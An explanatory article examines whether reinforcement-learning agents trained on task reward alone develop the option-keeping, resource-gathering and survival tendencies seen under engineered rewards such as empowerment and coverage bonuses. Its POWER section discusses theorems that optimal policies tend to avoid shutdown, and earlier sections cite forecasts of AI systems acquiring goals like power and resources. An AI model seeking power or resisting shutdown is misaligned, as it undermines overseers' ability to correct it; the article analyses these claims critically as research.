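# What engineered intrinsic rewards show about drives that emerge from task reward alone

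## What is an engineered intrinsic reward, and what is inferred from it?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in future. Usually the reward is a task reward, which scores only success at an assigned task, such as winning a game or fixing a software fault. Designers can also write an engineered intrinsic reward, which ignores the task and depends only on the agent's own experience or abilities, such as how rarely it has visited a place or how many things it could do from its current position. Agents that learn from such rewards tend to gather resources, stay alive and avoid dead ends. Some writers on AI safety expect agents that learn from task reward alone to develop the same tendencies, provided the tasks are varied enough.

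### Reinforcement learning at a fork

A very small environment is enough to define the terms. The agent starts each episode at a fork. The left door leads to a single room, L. The right door leads to a hall with four more doors, one each to rooms R1, R2, R3 and R4. Each door's destination is fixed, and the agent cannot go back. It cannot wait at the fork or in the hall, and once in a room it stays there until the episode ends.

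A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which here is only the agent's location. An action is a choice of door. A policy, written π(a | s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s, and training changes the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from that state onwards.

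Suppose the task is to reach R3, entering it earns a reward of 1, and γ is 0.9. An agent that goes right and then takes the door to R3 gets a return of 0.9, because the reward comes on the second step and is discounted once. For an agent that goes right and then picks a room at random, the value of the fork is a quarter of that, 0.225. Going left earns nothing.

An agent trained only on this task gets no practice at reaching R1. This is a general problem. For example, Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022) point out in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* that an agent that has learned to grasp a round object may fail with a square one. Designers usually address this by training on many tasks. They draw a new task for each episode and give the agent a description of it, g, along with the state, so the policy becomes π(a | s, g). The task distribution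 is the set of tasks together with how often each occurs, and training now raises the return averaged over it. Ngo (2022), in *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, imagines the same approach at a much larger scale, where a single network learns a wide range of tasks through ordinary language and computer interfaces, with rewards from human feedback and automated evaluations.

### Coverage bonuses and empowerment

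Designers turned to intrinsic rewards largely because task reward can be too rare to learn from. If only one room in ten thousand gives any reward, an agent that wanders at random may never find it. According to Aubret and colleagues, the main approach is to use a weighted sum of task reward and intrinsic reward, where either weight can be zero. Two families of intrinsic reward matter here, and they behave differently as training goes on.

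A coverage bonus is an intrinsic reward for reaching states that are new or rarely visited. In its simplest form, the program counts the visits to each state, N(s), and adds a reward of 1/√N(s) on arrival. The bonus therefore shrinks with repeated visits, from 1 on the first to 0.5 on the fourth, 0.1 on the hundredth and 0.01 on the ten-thousandth. Suppose the agent at the fork has made a hundred trips through the hall, spread evenly over the four rooms, and has never gone left. One more trip through the hall earns about 0.3 in bonuses (0.1 for the hall and 0.2 for the room), while a first visit to L earns 1, so the bonus now favours the left door. Once the agent has visited the states on both sides many times, the bonus is close to zero everywhere and only task reward is left to shape the policy.

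In large environments, an agent rarely visits the same state twice, so counting visits is of little use. Designers instead reward another quantity that tends to shrink as the agent becomes familiar with a state, such as its error in predicting what it will observe.

Empowerment measures how much an agent's choices can influence its future states, in bits. Klyubin and colleagues introduced it in 2005. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, motivate it with a corkscrew: most people would rather own one than not, even with no bottle to open. For a single step, the definition is

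E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where s is the current state, A the action and S′ the next state. I is mutual information, the amount that knowing the action tells an observer about the next state. It is a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s)

H(S′ | s) is the uncertainty about the next state before the observer knows the action, and it is high when many states could come next. H(S′ | A, s) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer knows the action. The maximum is taken over all probability distributions over the available actions, so E(s) is the most influence that actions taken in s could have on the next state.

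When each action has one certain outcome, the second term is zero. The first is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely. Salge and colleagues show that empowerment then reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states, which gives these values for the fork:

| State | Reachable in one step | One-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Fork | L, hall | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Hall | R1, R2, R3, R4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
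| L | L only | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |
| Each of R1 to R4 | itself only | log₂ 1 = 0 bits |

An agent whose reward is the empowerment of each state it enters therefore earns 2 for going right and 0 for going left. Variety in the next state counts only if the agent controls it. If every door in the hall led to a random room, the next state would be just as varied, but the agent's choice of door would not affect it, so the hall's empowerment would be 0 bits.

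The formula for empowerment contains no visit count. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that empowerment depends on the state, the dynamics of the environment and the available actions, and not on the agent's policy. The hall is therefore worth 2 bits on both the first visit and the ten-thousandth. In practice an agent has to use an estimate of empowerment, which can change during training, but familiarity alone does not reduce the true value. Empowerment therefore does little to make an agent explore. An agent that has found a highly empowered state can stay there at full reward while the rest of its world remains unknown to it, which is why Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity-based rewards.

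*Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Mohamed and Rezende, 2015) extends the definition to longer horizons by replacing the single action with a sequence of K actions and the next state with the state at the end of the sequence. With K = 2, the fork offers log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits, since the agent can end up in any of five rooms. The hall still offers 2 bits and L still offers none.

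E(s) is potential empowerment, the most influence an agent could have from a state. Effective empowerment is the influence a given policy actually exerts. If an agent in the hall always takes the door to R3, its effective empowerment is 0 bits, although its potential empowerment is 2 bits. Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Empowerment*, compare the two to a hiker who stays on a peak with many trails down and a hiker who sets off down one trail or another. Like the first hiker, an agent rewarded for potential empowerment heads for places with many choices but has no particular reason to use them.

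Skill discovery is related to both families. It trains an agent, without task reward, to learn a set of behaviours that an observer can tell apart by the states they reach. In a typical method, the agent receives a random label z, follows a policy π(a | s, z), and earns more reward the better a classifier can recover z from the states that follow. With five labels and a start at the fork, the best solution sends each label to a different room. The skills therefore spread out over the environment, much as they would under a coverage bonus, but the reward does not fade, because a skill that reaches R2 for the thousandth time is still as easy to recognise. These methods maximise something close to effective empowerment from a fixed starting point. They do not by themselves steer the agent towards states with high potential empowerment, and at the fork one skill in five goes straight into L.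 Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, connect the two by observing that the number of distinguishable skills available from a state sets a lower bound on its potential empowerment. They use an estimate based on the skills to reward a second policy, which learns to reach states where many skills are available.

### From engineered rewards to ordinary training

The inference from these agents to agents trained on tasks has three premises and a conclusion:

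1. Agents rewarded for empowerment or coverage gather resources, stay alive and keep their options open.
2. Gathering resources, staying alive and keeping options open raise task reward on many ordinary tasks.
3. Training on task reward reinforces behaviour that raises task reward.
4. Therefore an agent trained on many ordinary tasks will come to gather resources, stay alive and keep its options open, with no intrinsic reward for doing so.

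Premise 1 is the only one that concerns engineered rewards, and its support is experimental. For example, agents that Ji and colleagues trained for empowerment in Crafter, a survival game with crafting and enemies, collected materials and fought off attackers without any task reward. Salge and colleagues hypothesised a version of premise 2, in which empowerment motivates behaviour that helps with a range of goals. *The Geometry of Empowerment* gives a partial proof. In environments with a finite number of states, the potential empowerment of a state gives a lower bound on how well an agent starting there can adapt to a reward function it does not yet know, provided the possible reward functions are spread evenly in all directions. Premise 3 is close to a description of what reinforcement learning does, though much depends on exactly what gets reinforced.

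Ngo comes closest to stating the whole argument. Ngo argues that the goals most likely to carry over to new tasks are those that training reinforced across a broad range of environments, and that curiosity, empowerment and making money are candidates because they are useful in nearly all environments. In a footnote, Ngo notes that designers sometimes reward curiosity and empowerment directly, but finds it plausible that policies would learn to value them even without this, because they correlate with other rewards. A later version of the paper argues similarly that training could consistently reinforce the goal of acquiring resources, because many real tasks require it.

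Other sources connect these ideas more loosely. The forum post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* lists empowerment-driven agents that move to the centres of rooms, use keys, block lava and escape predators, and claims that nearly all final goals converge on empowerment as a means. AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* considers several sets of goals that training might give Agent-3, a hypothetical future system. In one, Agent-3 acquires goals such as knowledge, power and resources because they were correlated with reward during training.

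Salge and colleagues describe a similar but older argument from biology, the Behavioural Empowerment Hypothesis. It holds that organisms have evolved to act as though they were trying to raise their own empowerment whenever they have no particular goal. The reasoning comes from Klyubin and colleagues, who argued that survival and reproduction give too little feedback for evolution to fit a separate response to every situation. A general-purpose preference might instead arise as the solution to one problem and persist because it helps with others. The weak form of the hypothesis is only about behaviour, while the strong form adds that the organism actually computes something like empowerment.

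### Three things the conclusion could mean

Option-keeping means choosing states from which the agent can still reach many different outcomes. At the fork, it means going right. An agent might do this for at least three reasons, and we can't tell which from line 4 of the argument.

Instrumental option-keeping occurs only where it raises expected task reward. An agent that does not yet know which of R1 to R4 will pay goes right so that it can choose later; told that the reward is in L, it goes left. An option-keeping habit carries over to situations where it brings no task reward, but gives way when it becomes costly. An option-keeping drive persists even when the agent must give up task reward for it. The three come apart when the expected reward on each side of the fork changes:

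| | Right pays more | Both pay the same | Left pays more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instrumental option-keeping | right | no settled preference | left |
| Option-keeping habit | right | right | left |
| Option-keeping drive | right | right | right, up to some price |

The sources above do not all make the same kind of claim. The Behavioural Empowerment Hypothesis concerns what organisms do when they have no specific goal, so it amounts to a claim about habit (the middle column). Ngo's footnote describes policies coming to value empowerment, which suggests at least a habit and possibly a drive. The forum post's claim about final goals is instrumental.

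Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly separates three claims in a related argument. The first is that power would help an agent reach its goals, the second is that the agent will pursue power, and the third concerns how far it will go to get it. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but it does not follow that Thorstad would rob a bank, since Thorstad also cares about the welfare of others and the rule of law. Premise 2 is a claim of the first kind. Habit and drive both go beyond it, and they differ in how much the agent will give up.

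Each conclusion needs its own evidence. To show that an agent keeps its options open instrumentally, an experimenter has to vary the tasks and check whether its choice of door changes with the expected reward. If an agent always goes right but is tested only on tasks where going right yields more reward, it could belong in any row of the table.

Evidence for a habit has to come from choices between options with equal external reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) notes that an agent that cares only about external reward may be indifferent between such options. It still has to go through one door or the other, so one agent going right is weak evidence of a habit. The evidence would be stronger if many separately trained agents consistently tended to go right, and did so more often than agents whose training tasks never made the hall worth entering.

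To measure a drive, the experimenter has to increase the reward in L and record how much the agent gives up by going through the right door. The experimenter also has to check that the agent has learned what reward L contains, because an agent that hadn't would go right as well. With an engineered reward, the value of going right is known in advance. If the designers give empowerment a weight of 0.1 and task reward a weight of 1, entering the hall is worth 0.2, and when no room on the right contains any reward, a fully trained agent will pass up any reward in L smaller than that. Nobody sets such a weight in an agent trained on task reward alone, so experimenters have to measure whether it has acquired one.

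## What do experiments with engineered rewards establish?

Premise 1 rests on a series of experiments that began with very small simulations. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, simulated a cart that a controller could push left or right, with a pole hinged to its top. For each position of the pole, they calculated its empowerment, measured as how much a choice among all 1,024 possible sequences of ten pushes could influence the pole's final angle. The controller always made the push that led to the state with more empowerment. It kept the pole upright, although its instructions never mentioned balancing. Near the vertical, the controller can still send the pole either way, but once the pole leans too far it will fall whatever the cart does, so its empowerment is zero.

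Calculations like this need a model of the environment and soon become impractical as the number of states grows. Mohamed and Rezende therefore trained neural networks to estimate empowerment from images of small grid worlds, over a horizon of five steps. In a world with a locked door, empowerment was highest around the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) gave their agents an exact model of a Minecraft-like world of blocks. Before each move, the program simulated 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from each state the agent could enter next, and counted the different locations where they ended. An agent that could climb one block at a time built staircases, and a flying agent cleared blocks out of its way. When a stream of lava divided the world, the climbing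 agent usually fetched a block, bridged the stream and crossed it. It also avoided the lava without any penalty for dying, because a dead agent can't move.

Another agent, which could not climb, mostly stayed where it was. Its estimated empowerment included all the places it could reach by digging down, but it could not have got back up afterwards, so it kept the option of digging and never dug.

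### Two policies in one episode

In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji and colleagues trained agents for empowerment in much larger environments, without giving them a model. Their algorithm is called Skills Estimate Empowerment, and it trains two policies together. In Craftax-Classic, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, each training episode works like this:

1. The first policy, which seeks empowered states, acts for 100 steps. The program records the state it reaches, s₀.
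2. The program draws a random skill label z, and a second policy carries out that skill for up to 900 steps.
3. A classifier learns to work out z from s₀ and a later state, s₊. The skill policy earns more reward the better the classifier does.
4. To estimate the empowerment of a state, the program takes the reward it expects the skill policy to earn from there and averages it over eight random labels. The first policy receives this estimate as its reward.

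The reward for a skill is based on log [q(z | s₀, s₊) / p(z)], where p(z) is the probability of drawing the label and q is the probability the classifier assigns to it after seeing the outcome. Suppose the agent in the fork has four equally likely skills. From the hall, each can lead to a different room, so a perfect classifier gives the right label a probability of 1 and the reward is log₂(1 ÷ ¼) = 2 bits. From L, all four skills end in the same place, so the classifier can only guess and the reward is log₂(¼ ÷ ¼) = 0 bits. Both figures match the true empowerment of those states. In larger environments, the estimate is a lower bound on empowerment as long as the program predicts the skill rewards accurately, because clumsy skills or a poor classifier can only reduce the estimate.

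The switch in the middle of the episode matters a lot. Skill discovery usually starts from the same state every time, but here the first policy depends on what the agent could do from the states it reaches, and switching lets the skills train in those states. When Ji and colleagues removed the switch and trained both policies from the usual starting state, the first policy unlocked few achievements in Crafter. In a separate robot test, the gripper ended up far from the blocks it could have moved.

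### What the agent did in Crafter

Crafter tracks 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or defeating a zombie, which were not part of the reward. After a billion steps of training, the agent consistently unlocked 7 to 8 of them per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier intrinsic exploration methods with the same amount of training. In one episode, the first policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From there, depending on the skill, the agent made a pickaxe, planted a sapling, collected stone, built a furnace or defeated an enemy.

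The score covers both halves of the episode, but only the first policy seeks out states with many options. The skills then use those options up, so the score doesn't purely measure keeping options open. The agents it was compared with also had no task reward, so the results don't show how an agent trained on the achievements themselves would behave.

Early in training, agents built shelters from plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, and Ji and colleagues show examples of building from all five training runs. The agents also learned to dodge and kill zombies and skeletons. These examples are selected episodes, so they establish that the behaviour occurred but not how often.

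Ji and colleagues also compared this agent with one that earned a reward of 1 for every step until it died. The second agent learned to survive but did not learn the more complex crafting, so the crafting was more than a by-product of staying alive. The comparison is also a small piece of evidence that, within a single world, the choice of reward strongly affects which of these behaviours appear.

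### What the designers supplied

Ji and colleagues had to make several choices based on knowledge of the environment to get these results with empowerment. The most important was what to count as an outcome. In Crafter, they counted only the agent's inventory, 12 numbers for materials and tools. They left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent with full control over its health would also have skills for lowering it.

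This makes gathering materials less surprising, since the reward in effect measures how many ways the agent could change what it carries. The reward may even partly explain the shelters, because placing a table or a plant uses up items. Survival is a more indirect result, because the inventory doesn't include the agent's health.

This choice changed what a simulated four-legged robot learned to do in an arena with a ball. When outcomes included all 42 measurements of the robot and ball, the first policy walked to the centre of the arena and stayed there. When outcomes included only the ball's two coordinates, the first policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked it in different directions.

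The designers also chose a horizon. In Crafter, the later state given to the classifier comes an average of 20 steps after s₀, compared with 100 in the robot experiments. Klyubin and colleagues call the horizon the main free variable of empowerment. In their example, chasing prey takes time and energy, which lowers a predator's empowerment over the next few moments, but a successful hunt raises it over a longer period. The same formula can therefore favour hunting or not hunting, depending on the horizon.

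Finally, Ji and colleagues restricted the classifier to scoring a skill by z · (φ(s₊) − φ(s₀)), where φ is a learned numerical summary of a state. The classifier can therefore recognise a skill only by the direction in which the skill moves that summary. In the robot experiments, they also added random noise to the classifier's input states. Restrictions like these matter because empowerment can be infinite when outcomes are continuous. If a robot could set one joint to any of a million slightly different angles, and the classifier could tell them apart, a twitch of that joint would give log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits of empowerment.

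Something similar happened when Ji and colleagues let the classifier use any function of the two states. In the version that counted all 42 measurements, the estimated empowerment rose, but the robot explored less and stopped far from the centre. In the version that counted only the ball, the skills barely moved it, and over all of training it entered 280 of the arena's 576 squares instead of 539.

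The full skill reward includes a term that discourages exploration, so in Crafter Ji and colleagues left it out for the first 30% of training and then phased it in. The agent unlocked far fewer achievements when the term was in place throughout. It unlocked more than nine without the term, the highest count in these experiments. But the reward was then no longer an estimate of empowerment, so the agent was not, strictly speaking, maximising empowerment.

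Coverage bonuses can go wrong in similar ways. For example, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) shows that a bonus based on visit counts can reward an agent for keeping a randomly changing display switched on, even though the agent learns nothing about the world from the display.

### Would another reward lead to the same place?

The experiments show that some environments contain states with many options and that a learner can find them. They also show how an agent behaves when it pursues such states. If agents had failed to find these states even when rewarded directly for it, it would be hard to believe that they would find them as a side effect of learning something else.

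However, these experiments would give the same results whether or not task-trained agents develop an option-keeping habit. Suppose one team rewards an agent for entering the hall and it learns to go right, while another team rewards an agent for entering L and it learns to go left. We can't infer from either result which door an agent would choose after training on a mixture of tasks, because the designers picked the destination when they wrote the reward. The survival agent in Crafter is a real example of this.

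Salge and colleagues distinguish a drive, the immediate cause of a behaviour, from the evolutionary process that produced the drive. In their experiments, they installed the drive themselves. Klyubin and colleagues suggest that evolution might favour empowered organisms, but they do not propose a specific mechanism, and they think it unlikely that organisms measure and maximise empowerment directly. Applying these results to task-trained agents requires a further explanation of how task reward, in place of evolution, could produce the drive. None of these empowerment experiments used task reward.

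### The argument from need

The existence of engineered rewards can also count against the inference. Designers add them because task reward alone often fails to produce enough exploration. If it made agents curious and keen to keep their options open, designers would have little reason to add other rewards.

The standard example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player collects keys and treasure while avoiding traps. According to Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, an agent that acts at random earns a reward only about once in every half a million steps. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, added a coverage bonus. They fixed one neural network with random weights and trained a second network to predict its output on the screens the agent had seen. The second network makes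 large errors on unfamiliar screens, and these errors serve as the bonus. They compared average scores with and without it on six games that are hard to explore:

| Game | Task reward plus bonus | Task reward only |
|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 |

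The bonus made a large difference on three of the games and little or none on the others. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, found an even narrower benefit when they tested several bonuses with the same learning algorithm and the same amount of training. The bonuses helped on *Montezuma's Revenge*, but on most of the other hard games they did no better than occasionally taking a random action, and on easier games they often lowered the score.

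A more basic reply is that these failures happen during learning. An agent that never finds a reward has nothing to reinforce, which is a separate matter from what a successful learner ends up valuing. Salimans and Chen provide good evidence that finding the reward was the obstacle. They recorded one demonstration of *Montezuma's Revenge* and started the agent near the end of it, where the next reward was close. Whenever at least 20% of attempts matched the demonstration's score from that point, they moved the start a little earlier. Eventually the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500 with no intrinsic reward.

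This result answers the argument from need, but it doesn't support the inference. The agent learned one game from one demonstration, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the game randomly repeated some of its actions. Nobody tested whether the agent had acquired a preference for keeping its options open.

Language models are a harder case for the reply, because their answers can lose variety even when they find plenty of reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks a model's answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards the correct ones. *Unlocking Exploration in RLVR* (2025) reports that models consistently and quickly come to favour a narrow set of high-reward answers. *Guided-RLVR* (2026) notes that a model can become more accurate on a single attempt while covering fewer solutions over many attempts. Designers have responded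 with new bonuses, such as the intrinsic reward in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) for differences among a group of answers to the same question.

Here task reward itself seems to reduce the variety in what a model does. That variety is closer to effective empowerment than to potential empowerment. An agent that always goes through the hall to R3 shows no variety, yet it passes through the state with the most options every time. Similarly, a model that settles on one way of solving a problem could still prefer situations that leave many actions open to it. The loss of variety is evidence against a drive to explore, but it mostly doesn't bear on whether the model has a drive to keep its options open.

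The same difference between exploring and keeping options open appears in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it also weakens premise 1. Burda and colleagues noticed that once their agent had collected every reward it could reliably get, it often kept taking risks, such as jumping back and forth over a moving skull. They suggest that these moments still earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. They also let the bonuses continue after a game ended, so the agent had less to lose by dying and explored more. Agents with a coverage bonus may therefore take risks that an agent seeking empowerment would avoid.

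Burda and colleagues' agent was also bad at saving keys. The first level has four keys and six doors, each key works only once, and the final room is behind two doors. To reach it, the agent has to leave two easier doors shut and give up the immediate reward for opening them. Saving the keys is instrumental option-keeping because it helps later in the game, but the agent rarely happened to do it. Burda and colleagues concluded that the bonus was too small to make up for the reward the agent would lose by waiting. Even after the reply, then, the argument from need is right that task reward can reinforce option-keeping only if the agent tries it during training and gets far enough to benefit.

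## Do task reward and intrinsic reward favour the same behaviour?

Suppose the agent at the fork explores well enough to find the best policy for whatever reward it receives. If the reward is empowerment, the agent always goes right, because empowerment is 2 bits in the hall and zero in L. With a task reward, the best choice depends on how often each room gives the reward and when the agent learns which room that is.

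### When the agent learns its task

At the start of each episode, the designers put a reward of 1 in one of the five rooms, chosen uniformly at random. We set γ to 1 to keep the arithmetic simple, so later rewards count in full.

If the agent learns which room pays before it chooses a door, its best policy is to walk straight there, which earns 1 in every episode. That means going left in the one-fifth of episodes when L pays. An agent that always went right would earn only 0.8 on average, so training would discourage that preference. The number of doors in the hall has no value in itself, since a corridor with a single door would serve just as well for reaching R3.

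If the agent goes through the first door before learning which room has the reward, it should always go right. From the hall it can collect the reward whenever it is in R1, R2, R3 or R4, for an average of 0.8, compared with 0.2 for going left.

If the agent never finds out, it has a one-in-five chance wherever it goes. Both doors earn 0.2, and task reward gives training no reason to favour either. (With γ at 0.9, the left door would come out slightly ahead, by 0.2 to 0.18, because going through the hall takes an extra step.)

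Write g for the room that pays and r for the return. The best average return in each case is:

- Before the fork: E_g [ max over door and room of r ] = 1
- After the fork: max over door of E_g [ max over room of r ] = 0.8
- Never: max over door and room of E_g [ r ] = 0.2

The only difference is where the average over tasks, E_g, is taken. A choice inside the average can depend on the task, while a choice outside it has to serve all the tasks. Options are valuable when the agent has to choose a door without knowing the task but can choose a room once it knows.

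The frequency of each task matters as well. Suppose L pays in 60% of episodes and each of the other rooms in 10%. An agent that learns its task after the fork should now go left, since that earns 0.6 and going right earns 0.4. If the designers add a bonus of β for each bit of empowerment, entering the hall earns an extra 2β, so going right becomes the better choice once β is above 0.1. The same calculation for the other cases gives this table:

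| When the agent learns its task | Best policy, equal chances | β needed to always go right | Best policy, L pays 60% | β needed to always go right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fork | left in 20% of episodes | above 0.5 | left in 60% of episodes | above 0.5 |
| After the fork | always right | none | always left | above 0.1 |
| Never | no preference | anything above 0 | always left | above 0.25 |

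The doors and each state's empowerment stay the same throughout. Only the task distribution and when the agent learns its task change, so these determine whether task reward and an empowerment reward favour the same behaviour.

A policy that receives a description of its task along with the state, π(a | s, g), belongs in the top row. So does the network that Ngo imagines, if it reads its instructions before it acts. If each of the five rooms is equally likely to be the goal, such an agent still goes through the hall in 80% of episodes, because four of the rooms are on that side. An observer who only counted its visits to the hall could mistake this for a preference for keeping options open.

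Task descriptions often leave something out, though. An instruction to fix a software fault usually doesn't include the fault's location. Suppose the description lists three rooms, each equally likely to contain the reward, and the agent learns which one does after going through the first door. If L is one of the three, going right earns 2/3 on average and going left earns 1/3, so the agent should go right in every episode. If the description lists only L and one room on the right, the two doors tie. Options can therefore be valuable to an agent that knows its task from the start, but only because something is still uncertain when it makes an irreversible choice.

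### POWER and the optimal-policy theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, study the value of options across many possible reward functions. Their measure of a state, POWER, is the optimal value attainable from it, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E_R [ V*_R(s, γ) − R(s) ]

The reward function R assigns a reward to every state. V*_R is the return of the best policy for R, starting from s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent cannot control the reward it gets for already being in s. The factor at the front converts the total into an average reward per step. In this setting episodes never end, and an agent that stays in a room collects the room's reward at every step.

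If exactly one of the five rooms gives a reward of 1 per step, and each room is equally likely to be the one, the hall has a POWER of 0.8 and L has 0.2. If L is the rewarded room in 60% of cases, the hall has 0.4 and L has 0.6. These values equal the returns of the agent that learns its task after the fork, because POWER averages over reward functions after the best policy for each has been found. It therefore measures a state's value to an agent that learns its reward function on arrival.

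POWER depends on the distribution of reward functions. If the distribution rewards only a dead end, that dead end has the highest POWER of any state. To get a more general result, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. They say an action tends to be optimal if, for every reward function, it is strictly better than the alternative in at least as many reassignments as it is strictly worse.

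Suppose the agent at the fork cares about its average reward over the long run, and the five rooms give five different rewards. The best room is then on the right in four-fifths of the reassignments. The proof relies on the fact that swapping the rewards of L and R1 turns any reward function that makes L the best room into one that makes R1 the best. Each reward function that favours left is therefore paired with a different one that favours right, so left can't be favoured by more reward functions than right. The argument applies whenever the long-run outcomes on one side include a copy of those on the other.

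Turner and colleagues also prove a version that holds for every discount factor, but it requires a closer match between the two sides. The fork doesn't meet this requirement, because the agent reaches L in one step and the other rooms in two.

The long-run theorem implies that most reward functions make it optimal for an agent to avoid shutdown if shutdown leads to a single state it can never leave and staying on leads to many possible long-run outcomes. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with *Pac-Man*, where dying leads straight to one "game over" state and staying alive keeps thousands of outcomes available. The result doesn't depend on the game's usual score.

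However, this is a claim about most reward functions, each with its own optimal policy. If five agents at the fork were each trained to reach a different room, four would go right and one would go left. The agent trained to reach R3 would go right even if R1, R2 and R4 did not exist, because R3 is there. The agent trained to reach L would go left every time and lose no reward by doing so.

The count does not imply that a single agent trained on all five tasks will favour the right. If that agent finds out which task it has at the start, it behaves like the agent trained on that task alone. If it never finds out, it can do no better than optimise the average of the five reward functions, which is 0.2 in every room and so gives it no preference.

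The count also gives every reassignment equal weight. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions may be more likely than others in practice, and that designers usually try to specify good ones. They also caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, though later theorems extend the argument to some trained agents.

Seeking POWER can be a mistake even for optimal agents. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. One action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3, but the first action is optimal for only a third of reward functions. The state with more POWER offers an additional outcome, but for most goals going there is a detour. Its POWER can still be higher because POWER is an average, which can rise when a few reward functions gain a lot even if most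 lose a little.

An agent also gains nothing from options it can't find. In another of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses between a place with two outcomes that are easy to reach and a place with three, two of which each require one particular action out of 10^(10^10). POWER is higher for the second place, because it assumes an optimal policy for every reward function. They therefore define a variant based on the policies the agent knows, which is higher for the first place until the agent discovers those two actions. The variant is the more relevant measure during training, when the agent may not have found all its options.

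### Where POWER and empowerment disagree

POWER and empowerment both summarise the set of futures that an agent can bring about from a state. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, explains that such summaries have to agree when one state's set of futures contains another's. The first state is then at least as valuable for every possible reward function, and any measure that never falls when futures are added will rank it at least as high.

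The hall and L are not related in this way. An agent in the hall can't get to L, and an agent in L can't get to R1. Ranking them therefore requires more information. POWER uses a distribution of reward functions, which Oberman notes is the part of the power-seeking theorems that critics attack. Empowerment uses no rewards and depends on how easily an observer could tell the futures apart. Making L yield reward more often therefore changes the POWER of both states but not their empowerment.

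The two measures also grow at very different rates as options are added. Suppose a hall leads to n rooms, and each room's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The hall's POWER is the expected value of the best of n draws, which is n/(n + 1), while its one-step empowerment is log₂ n.

| Rooms | POWER | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| 2 | 0.667 | 1 bit |
| 4 | 0.8 | 2 bits |
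| 512 | 0.998 | 9 bits |
| 1,024 | 0.999 | 10 bits |

Going from one room to two raises POWER by 0.17, while going from 512 to 1,024 raises it by about 0.001. An empowerment reward increases by one bit in both cases. The POWER figures depend on the reward distribution, and extra rooms would stay valuable for longer if a few of them could have extremely high rewards. Still, if an agent keeps collecting options when rewarded for empowerment, that is poor evidence that task reward would make it do the same.

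Turner and colleagues raise two further objections to empowerment as a measure of control. In one of their environments, empowerment changes with whether the horizon is an odd or even number of steps, however long the horizon gets. Empowerment also depends only on where the agent can end up. Two states that offer the same number of final outcomes can therefore have equal empowerment, even if only one lets the agent choose what happens on the way independently of where it finishes.

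*The Geometry of Empowerment*, published in October 2026, gives the most precise account so far of how empowerment relates to reward. In it, Ji and colleagues prove that potential empowerment is a kind of radius:

E(s) = min over q of max over p in P(s) of D_KL(p ‖ q)

P(s) is the set of all distributions over future states that the agent could bring about from s. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The empowerment of s is the distance between a central distribution q and the reachable distribution p furthest from it, with q chosen to make that distance as small as possible. From the hall, q gives each room a 25% chance. If a policy always goes to R3, or always to any other single room on that side, its distribution is log₂(1 ÷ 0.25) = 2 bits away from q.

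States with high empowerment are central, but not always spatially. In one grid world, a key at the end of a hallway opens areas that are otherwise closed. An agent that seeks potential empowerment fetches the key and then goes to the middle of the world. An agent that knew its task from the start would need the key only if its destination was in a closed area.

Their lower bound on adaptation to an unknown reward applies when the reward of each state is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. In the simplest version every state has the same variance, equal to the number of states. The agent sees the rewards and then picks the best of its skills. Its expected reward, J, satisfies

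J(s) ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

where I is the mutual information between skills and future states, in natural units (1 bit is about 0.69 of these). The fork has seven states. For an agent that starts in the hall, has one skill for each room on the right, and cares about the long run, I is 1.39 and the bound guarantees an expected reward of about 0.7. The true figure is about 2.7. From L, both figures are zero. The bound is correct but loose, and Ji and colleagues find that it becomes looser as the number of distinct skills grows.

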